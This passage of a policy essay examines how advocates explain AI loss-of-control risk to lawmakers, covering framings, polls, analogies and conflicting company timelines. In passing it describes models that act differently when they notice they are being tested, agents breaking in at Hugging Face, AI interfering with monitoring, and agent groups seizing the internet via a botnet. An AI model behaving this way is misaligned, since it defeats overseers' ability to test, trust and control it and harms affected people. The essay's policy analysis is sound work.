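Exercises have players make decisions that a scenario only describes, such as the committee vote in AI 2027 on whether to slow down. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race, has players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, has run exercises in which players act as senior American officials during a crisis over AGI. Players must decide with incomplete information while a rival may be pulling ahead. They may learn from experience why a company keeps building a product it fears, which is the fourth step of the loss-of-control argument.

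The designer of a game decides some of the other steps in advance. If the rules make a poorly supervised AI system act against its makers, players who neglect safety will see a disaster, but all they learn about the second and third steps is what the designer believes. An organiser who wants to explain the threat model should tell players which outcomes the rules fix, and give the reasons for them afterwards.

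Facilitators can learn a good deal by watching people play and asking about their choices, but not whether a player will still think differently six months later. To find that out, they would need to question players before the game, straight after it and months later, and compare their answers with those of similar officials who had only read a briefing.

### Bridges, medicines and aircraft

García Martínez uses a comparison with other industries when she briefs parliamentarians. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its greatest expected load. Drug companies must test a medicine in several phases before a regulator approves it, and regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. She sets out the argument in three lines, which amount to this:

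1. AI is comparable to other high-risk industries.
2. Those industries have to meet strict safety standards.
3. AI should therefore have to meet strict safety standards too.

Critics can attack the second premise by arguing that existing standards are excessive. Anyone who thinks drug regulators already delay useful medicines for too long will not want to copy their standards. García Martínez also warns that the conversation can drift to the example itself, so a parliamentarian may spend much of a 45-minute meeting discussing drug approval.

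Whether the first premise is true depends on why governments regulate the other industries. They do so partly because a failure can kill people who couldn't judge the risk. AI is similar in this respect if at least one of the catastrophic threat models is sound. Someone who rejects all of them has little reason to accept the comparison, so an advocate still has to explain how AI could cause a disaster.

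Safety standards also depend on tests that can predict failure, and the analogy between AI and bridges is weaker here. Engineers know roughly what load a bridge will have to carry. Developers cannot list everything that people will ask a general-purpose AI system to do, and some models recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. A critic could conclude that certificates for AI would be worth little. An advocate could answer that nobody should open a bridge whose strength engineers cannot test. The advocate has the stronger case when the harm would be irreversible, but that case supports delaying the most dangerous systems until better tests exist, and advocates who want such a delay should state this openly.

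Approval before sale would also come too late for a system that does harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses is a closer analogy, because its safety rules cover the research itself.

### Nuclear weapons and pandemics

The one-sentence statement of 2023 placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison is only about how much priority these dangers deserve, but listeners may assume they also work the same way.

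Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison when the subject is diplomacy. In PBS's *Fmr National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*, the interviewer asked whether AI would require talks with China like the nuclear arms talks, and Sullivan said there would absolutely be talks. The nuclear history shows that rivals can limit a weapon they both fear without trusting each other. AI would be harder to inspect, however, because anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, whereas a bomb needs scarce material. A warhead also has no goals of its own, so someone who thinks of AI as a bomb will worry about which country has it, as Vance did, and may overlook the possibility that its owner cannot control it.

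The harm from biological misuse would be a pandemic, so officials can draw directly on what they know about surveillance, vaccines and hospital capacity. A pandemic is a looser analogy for loss of control. Copies of an AI system could cross borders as quickly as an infection, and a government that waited for certainty could act too late in either case. But public health officials have past outbreaks to learn from, and an AI system, unlike a virus, could read the government's plans. A minister who prepared for AI as she would for influenza might build a good monitoring system without considering that the AI could interfere with it.

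## Is it better to speak of extinction or of harms people already see?

An advocate who can explain a threat model still has to decide what to mention first. Some begin with human extinction, because that is what they fear. Others begin with a national security emergency, which officials already take seriously, or with harms that voters recognise, such as lost jobs and chatbots that befriend children. None of these openings explains how people could lose control of AI. The choice mostly affects who keeps listening and what they think the problem is.

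### Saying "extinction"

ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour plain speech. Nate Soares, the institute's president, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people should state their beliefs about the danger "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. He thinks listeners dismiss a speaker who seems ashamed of the claim and take it more seriously when the speaker treats it as obvious.

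García Martínez adds that advocates who change their message to please each party will lose the trust of both. Parliamentarians signed ControlAI's statement even though it used the word "extinction". The first ten or so were the hardest to persuade, because signing seemed riskier when no colleague had done it. Once 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing García Martínez to other parliamentarians. Later signatories may therefore have relied on their colleagues' judgement as much as on the argument.

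Talk of extinction can also be hard to believe. *Big bang, low bar* quotes critics in the Washington Post who said such claims "sound closer to a religion than research". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe, however. In January 2026, peers discussed superintelligence in two debates, one of them about an international moratorium. Some members now take the subject seriously, but debates attract those who are already interested, so these two may not reflect the views of the whole House.

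### Calling it a national security emergency

Some advocates think American policymakers see little difference between a disaster that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. On this view, an advocate can call either a national security emergency and avoid an argument about the word "extinction". The national security label also directs the problem to agencies that already have staff, money and legal powers.

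Campaigners combine the two messages. ControlAI's statement mentions both extinction and national security, and *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* describes the supporters as a coalition of more than 110 UK lawmakers "recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat". The signatures therefore can't show which message persuaded the signatories, or whether fewer would have signed a statement that mentioned only one.

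Presenting AI risk as a matter of national security may lead officials to think first of a foreign enemy. If they fear that China might build more powerful AI, the natural remedy is to build it faster at home. That would intensify the competition that makes loss of control more likely, so advocates who use this message have to add straight away that the threat could come from a country's own AI.

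### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI could cause human extinction but advise against building a public campaign around it. They give three psychological reasons:

- People defend themselves against reminders of their own death by avoiding or rejecting the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI that rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
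- People engage more with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

These ideas come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the same effects occur with AI.

In a message test on 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. On average, each person saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages they might otherwise all rate highly.

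Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came next, and did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

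The test supports only the conclusion that Americans in late 2025 found these particular messages about jobs and children more motivating than these about extinction. It cannot show that the extinction messages had no effect, because one theme has to come last even if all six motivate people. Three messages are also a small sample of what an advocate might say about a theme, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Nobody in the test actually signed a petition. In focus groups, people who cared about jobs rarely connected the issue with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

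Trippenbach and colleagues also use a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). In that survey, 57 percent worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. But Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60 percent of people in various polls worry about losing control of AI, so the level of concern alone does not favour talking about everyday harms. AI as a whole ranked below war, climate change and unemployment when people listed important problems.

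Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero after the 2023 extinction statement and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported that a 16-year-old had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. They call this evidence illustrative. It predates Jacob Coxon's widely read warning of September 2026, which people may have found easier to believe because it followed the break-in at Hugging Face.

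Focusing on everyday harms has a drawback too, because the resulting laws may do nothing about a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to broad measures such as independent audits, which governments could later extend to larger risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. But they warn that a campaign could get no further than age limits or parental controls, or could provoke opponents to dismiss it as a moral panic. The table shows how much would have to be added to laws written for chatbot users before they addressed loss of control.

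| Measure to protect chatbot users | What it would also need for loss of control |
|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Tests for deception and evasion of oversight, including on systems used only inside the company |
| Independent audits | Access to unreleased models and to records of their training |
| Liability for harm | A way to act in advance, since nobody could compensate for an irreversible loss of control |
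| Protection for whistleblowers | Cover for staff who report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone |
| Age limits | Nothing would make them relevant |

A legislator who knows only about the suicides has no reason to ask for anything in the second column. So an advocate who starts with harms to children still has to explain the other threat model, preferably while the bill is being drafted.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

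Critics of the extinction message say it makes people care less about the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies benefit from the diversion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines one version of this claim, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction. Even if the talk increased investment, critics would still have to show that investment makes people neglect present harms.

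Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how headlines about AI affect individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

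Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of harm, the likelihood of that harm within ten years, and its impact if it happened. The table gives the effect of the existential-threat headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks effects that were still statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Scale | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
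| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, the last three rows should be negative. Only the impact rating from the May experiment is negative. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The paper's title is a little too firm for this evidence. Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich press release that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

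The headlines in the first row twice raised participants' ratings of existential harm. This bears on the advice to avoid mentioning extinction, because the ratings should not have risen if people simply rejected reminders of death. The increase was small, and participants still thought immediate harms more likely. Both studies are therefore compatible with a public that worries more about present harms but can also listen to warnings about later ones.

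These experiments provide little evidence about whether talk of extinction distracts governments. A participant can give two dangers high ratings without having to choose between them, but a committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Present harms can also lead legislators to the larger question. García Martínez reports that sexualised deepfakes made some parliamentarians doubt existing law and want to understand AI better.

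### Polls as an argument to legislators

Advocates also use public opinion to show legislators that supporting regulation is politically safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely US voters taken on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute favours government regulation of advanced AI, though it describes its research as independent and says it aims to inform policymakers. It recruited voters through online panels that people choose to join and weighted the answers to match the electorate.

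Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and to a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66 to 21 percent. Eighty-four percent agreed that loss of control is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems.

The two highest figures come from statements that voters could accept or reject, with no opposing argument attached, which tends to increase agreement. The off-switch question also didn't specify a mechanism, so a legislator who cites the 86 percent can't tell whether those voters want the government to control advanced chips, companies to be able to withdraw a model, or someone to be able to cut the power to a data centre. The figure also doesn't show that voters know why a capable system might resist being switched off.

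Support for federal oversight varied with the wording, from 59 to 78 percent across eight questions, and was lowest for "national-security testing". Mandatory safety testing before release got 71 percent, with 72 percent of both Democrats and Republicans in favour. National-security testing was supported by 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats. The two proposals may have differed in other ways, but this result gives campaigners reason to doubt that the word "security" will unite the parties.

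The poll's finding of overwhelming concern about loss of control is consistent with existential risk ranking last in the message test. Voters may readily agree that a danger is serious but be more willing to sign a petition about jobs. Willingness to act probably matters more for a legislator deciding how to spend a year, and the poll included no question about whether voters would change their vote over AI.

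### Testing the openings on legislators

The evidence on how legislators respond to different framings is much thinner. In an experiment in late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 US state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information and some only introduced the think tank that sent them. The stories and expert information were about either competition with China and the economy or social and ethical harms, such as the wrongful arrest of a man after facial recognition misidentified him.

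Emails with stories raised engagement, meaning clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, by 30 percent compared with the plain introduction, about as much as expert information did. Emphasizing social harms worked as well as emphasizing competition in both parties. This is some support for starting with harms people already see, but the emails did not mention extinction, and the researchers did not measure what anyone understood or believed.

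A direct test would randomly assign whole legislative offices to one of three briefings, so that colleagues heard the same version. One briefing would open with extinction, one with a national security emergency, and one with effects on jobs and children. The speaker, length and explanation of the threat model would be the same in all three. Such an experiment is possible, since Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals.

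Participants would answer the same questions before the briefing, just after it and three months later. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and just after a Harvard book talk, asking about the level of risk, their confidence in their answers and the priority the problem deserves. Participants should also explain the threat model in their own words, and a scorer who did not know which briefing they had attended could count the steps they got right.

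Researchers should also ask about the drawbacks of each opening. They could ask whether participants believed the speaker, now wanted to build AI faster to beat China, or would accept an age limit for chatbots as a sufficient response. Researchers could later check which bills the legislators sponsored.

The main difficulty is recruiting enough participants. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* reports survey answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states. A study that split that many legislators among three briefings would have 43 in each group, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more between two groups. Researchers could detect smaller differences by including staff or repeating the briefings in several legislatures, but they would need to report the answers of staff and legislators separately because the two might respond differently.

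## How does disagreement between AI companies about timelines affect persuasion?

When an advocate describes a harm AI could cause, a legislator is likely to ask how soon it could happen. People in the field call the answer a timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. AI companies have given timelines that seem to conflict, and a legislator who hears several may decide that nobody knows, that the company with the earliest date is advertising, or that he can believe whichever date suits him. But the companies are often forecasting different things, and some decisions would be the same whichever company turned out to be right.

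### What the companies have forecast

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. In a published summary, Anthropic (2025) said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use every interface available to a person doing digital work. Semafor reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that world-transforming AI could be two years away.

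OpenAI has a date for a narrower ability, an automated AI researcher. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company's internal goal was to have one by March 2028, but that it might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told 60 Minutes in April 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), an open letter by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, describes superintelligence as "now in sight" but gives no date.

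The best-known outside forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario. Its December 2025 model, summarised in @IT's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026), gives one date for AI that can develop software almost unaided and a later one for superintelligence.

| Speaker | Date of statement | Ability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
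| Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | World-transforming AI | Could be two years away |
| Amodei, Anthropic | September 2026 | Uncontrolled agents able to take over the internet | A worry for the next 6 to 12 months |
| Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a goal |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | April 2025 | AGI | Five to ten years |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025 | Superintelligence | "In sight", no date |
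| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Nearly autonomous software developer | May 2031 |
| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |

### Different dates or different abilities?

A minister who reads only the last column might conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI are about a year apart. Some of that gap may be real. AI with the talents of a prize-winning computer scientist could presumably do AI research, so Anthropic's forecast implies an automated researcher before March 2028. But OpenAI's date is a target, and companies sometimes set targets they expect to miss. Hassabis gives a later date, but by AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, which is a demanding standard.

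Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on the standard used. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has one question about "weakly general" AI, which has to pass several written tests and play an old video game, and another about a system that can also assemble a model car. Its forecasters have generally expected the second several years after the first, so a news report that "Metaculus predicts AGI" in a given year means little unless it specifies the question. Henry Papadatos, who heads SaferAI, told the Guardian that the term AGI made sense when AI systems could only play games such as chess and Go, but that today's systems are already fairly general.

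Careful forecasters avoid the term. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses one name for AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and so fully automates their work, and another for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. An official preparing for unemployment needs to know when the second kind will arrive, while the arrival of the first matters more to an official worried that AI will speed up its own development.

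Some disagreement about timelines would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, no matter how large they get, and that researchers need a different approach, so he and Amodei would still disagree about the date.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) traces such disagreements partly to the comparisons people make. Those who compare AI with cryptocurrency expect the results to fall far short of the promises. A comparison with electricity suggests decades of gradual change, because electric power made factories much more productive only after their owners reorganised them. People who expect AI to become an independent actor tend to compare it with biological evolution or a pandemic, and think the largest changes could come within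 years. These comparisons are not measurements, so an official can ask each speaker why AI should follow that precedent.

### Why the forecasts differ

Many forecasts of short timelines extrapolate from a single graph, METR's plot of AI models' time horizons. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

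Small changes in that rate change the forecast substantially. A one-hour horizon would have to double about 7.4 times to reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That would take 4.3 years if it doubled every seven months, but 2.5 years if it doubled every four. Two forecasters could accept all of METR's measurements and still disagree by almost two years because one gives more weight to the recent, faster part of the trend.

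The graph may also measure the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points out that such tests need tasks a computer can mark as passed or failed, which favours tidy problems over the messier work people do in their jobs. He compares the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own staff's work. Counting only tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, he finds that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. He thinks the gap between the forecasts and real work is widening.

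How much an AI system's unreliability matters depends on its use. A hospital could not use software that gives the right dose only half the time, but an attacker can often try again after failing. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack. At that rate, five attempts would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success, if each were independent and no failure alerted the defenders. A forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy is therefore compatible with a forecast that it will soon be dangerous.

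Forecasters also disagree about whether AI is already speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, describes METR's late 2026 report on an investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI that does AI research. Part of the evidence came from models Anthropic had not released, so outsiders who looked only at public models could reasonably have missed it.

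METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible obstacles from the published version. Officials therefore cannot check the part of the argument that matters most for the next few years. The newsletter Noahpinion reports that Anthropic's models improved performance on an open research problem by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given similar time. It also cautions that such data do not show when AI will fully automate the research.

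Much of the evidence for a fast timeline comes from Anthropic, while Naam's evidence for a slower one comes from OpenAI and Google. Naam says he used little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released anything as detailed. METR's estimate and Naam's could both be correct, since models can improve quickly on tests while their users still struggle to give them long, messy assignments. If a government required all the companies to report the same measurements, it would at least know whether the companies disagree about the facts.

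Physical limits are another source of disagreement. According to @IT, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later by about four years in December 2025, partly because its new model gave more weight to electricity shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply. Its earlier model had relied more heavily on AI improving its own software.

### How officials hear the disagreement

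On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his reasons. He argued that forecasters had expected one model to improve itself, leave the others behind and become superintelligent, but the leading models were scoring about the same on tests. Their makers kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. Sacks accepted that the models were improving, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) includes his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

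Sacks was right that no company had pulled far ahead, but his evidence could not refute the main forecast, because its date had not arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had said in April 2025 that AI agents would improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and AI would substantially speed up AI research only in 2027. Sacks also welcomed the close competition between five American companies because it "brings out the best in everyone". Someone who accepts the fourth step of the loss-of-control argument would think the same competition gives companies a reason to cut corners.

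That month Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, went further and said the idea of imminent AGI had been "proven wrong". A few months of disappointing progress could justify a later forecast, but they could not show that AGI was far away. The administration already favoured light regulation, so the slower forecast suited its policy. Officials may have chosen the expert whose view was convenient, but an official who sincerely expected slow progress would have said the same thing.

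In November 2025, Sacks also blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires, according to Fortune (2025). By January 2026, he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). Neither claim depends on when AI will reach any particular ability, so a better timeline forecast would not have rebutted either one.

Sacks left his White House role in March 2026. When Amodei called for slower development that September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI, "You guys are the frontier," and suggested they agree not to build superintelligence. In the remarks quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he no longer argued that events had refuted the warnings. He said the companies should slow down if their unreleased models really were dangerous, but should not use the danger to get special treatment from regulators. Trump called fears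 of AI destroying the world a "hoax", according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026).

Others take a precise date as a sign that the speaker is guessing. An editor at @IT recalls that AI 2027 at first seemed close to fortune-telling because it named a year, but recommends the later model as material for a thought experiment. This suggests advocates could do better by giving a range and explaining what would have to happen first.

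### When a date passes

AI 2027 also shows how a changed forecast can weaken a warning. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, HotNews.ro ran a headline saying, in translation, that the expert behind a grim prediction about humanity's future had changed his mind. Daniel Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the timing, writing that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. That is no reason to think a superintelligent system would be safer when it arrived, but a legislator who saw only the headline could easily believe he had withdrawn the warning.

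The dates then moved again. METR's report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano to expect rapid progress sooner. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano thought AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. The blogger disagreed with the AI Futures Project about 2027, putting the chance that an AI that fully automates AI research would arrive that year at substantial but below 50 percent. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something new, but a forecast that moves from 2027 to the 2030s and back may look like noise to an official who follows the subject only through headlines.

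In 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI by early 2027. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain". Lifland also quotes him as saying that AI cannot yet build its own successors without human involvement. If early 2027 passes without anything that meets Anthropic's definition of powerful AI, critics will have an easy example of a company that gave the government a date and missed it.

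Forecasts that are too slow can also mislead, but people tend to notice them less. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. An official who stops listening to anyone whose forecast was wrong would have to ignore many cautious forecasters too.

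The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking what evidence would count for or against a claim, and whether that evidence will arrive in time to act on. An advocate could answer in advance. She might say that she expects AI to do most of an AI company's research by 2028, and that slow progress on long, messy tasks through 2027 would make her push that date back but wouldn't change her reasons for expecting loss of control. If the date then passed, her listeners would know which part of her argument had failed.

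### What research on expert disagreement suggests

Most research on how people respond to expert agreement is about climate change. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), Sander van der Linden and colleagues studied about 1,100 Americans and told some of them that 97 percent of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. They then raised their estimate of the scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points. The researchers argue that this belief is a gateway, because people who see more agreement become more convinced and more worried, and then more willing to support action. These later effects were much smaller than the change in perceived agreement.

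Dan Kahan disputed the last part in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017). He reanalysed the data and argued that people who had read the message did not support action significantly more than people who had not. A 2024 study in 27 countries, by Bojana Većkalov and colleagues, found that the message corrected people's estimates of the consensus and slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it, but did not directly increase support for public action.

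Visible dissent may also reduce support for a policy. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found in *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (2014) that even a small minority of sceptical scientists made Americans less willing to back it. The format of a debate can make a minority look larger than it is. Derek Koehler (2016) told people how many experts were on each side of a question and showed some of them a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments saw less difference between questions where experts mostly agreed and questions where they were divided. A hearing with one witness for each view could have the same effect on legislators.

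This research transfers poorly to AI timelines. Climate scientists agree about the cause of warming, so telling people this corrects a mistake. But experts do not agree about when AI will reach any of the abilities in the table above, and an advocate who implied otherwise would mislead the listener. She could still accurately report narrower agreement, for example that people with very different timelines support better testing. The participants in these studies were also members of the public, who, unlike policymakers, have no staff or party leaders to consult. Nobody appears to have run an experiment on how policymakers respond to conflicting AI timelines, so claims that the disagreement weakens the case for regulation rest on anecdotes such as the reactions of Sacks and Krishnan.

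### When the companies disagree but the decision is the same

Suppose a government asks three companies how likely AI is to gain a certain dangerous ability by 2028, and they answer 60, 30 and 6 percent. Suppose also that the ability would cause a known loss if nobody had prepared for it, and that a precaution would prevent the whole loss. The precaution is worth its cost if the probability is higher than the cost divided by the loss. If it costs less than 6 percent of the loss, all three estimates justify it, and the government can set the disagreement aside.

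| What the precaution does | Probability needed | Company at 60% | Company at 30% | Company at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents a loss 20 times its cost | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but works only half the time | 10% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prevents a loss 3 times its cost | 33% | Yes | No | No |

The highest estimate is ten times the lowest, yet all three companies should support the first precaution. A minister would gain nothing by delaying it until they agreed on a probability. For the third precaution the disagreement matters a great deal, and research that might narrow it would be worth funding. The middle row shows that an apparently easy decision can depend on how well the precaution works, which the companies may also dispute.

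The example leaves out how long precautions take to introduce. If a government could introduce one in a week, it could wait for clearer evidence. But training inspectors or building secure laboratories may take years, so the government might have to start before it knows which company is right.

### September 2026

The companies' chief executives had to take sides on a real precaution when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

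Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two of work could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators.

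Altman agreed, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this endorses no particular policy. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, sided with Trump in opposing a slowdown.

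The executives' published remarks contain little about dates, although this disagreement looks like the third row of the table, where a costly measure divides people with different forecasts. ABC News describes some leaders as bristling at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety alone. A week earlier, Huang had said that AI companies were stressing security because they planned to sell security products. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him asking, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". These objections concern the speakers and who would write the rules, so a more accurate timeline would not settle them.

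Policymakers can accept the danger without trusting the person who describes it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. He adds that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A legislator who shares this position could write stricter rules than Amodei proposed.

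Independent evaluation comes closest to the precaution in the first row. Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, opposed limits negotiated by the leading AI companies but supported independent evaluation. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent auditors, and the head of Hugging Face asked to join Anthropic's programme. Keeping the promise has been harder. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that by December the companies were letting evaluators in but withholding some of what employees could see, partly to protect trade secrets.

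People who expect dangerous AI soon can also disagree about how much time they need to make it safe. Amodei's second essay proposes legislation requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

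Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's model predicts that the waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day version. The model predicts that this would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

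Those delays are of little use if making superintelligence safe will take many years, as Lifland believes, rather than a year or two. Neither essay gives a calculation of how long alignment research will take, so a legislator choosing between a short wait and a long pause would have to ask both men for one.

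## If lawmakers understand the argument, why might they still not act?

Events in Washington and London since September 2026 suggest that lawmakers may accept that the argument makes sense and still want more proof, fear that restraint would help China, dislike the bills on offer, or lack the time and votes to pass one. Advocates who brief lawmakers about AI often assume that people who understood the danger would act on it. If so, lawmakers who can follow the argument should mostly support new laws, and governments that have passed laws should mostly have heard a good explanation first. Nobody can test this directly, because hardly anyone has measured what lawmakers understand.

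### How much proof is enough?

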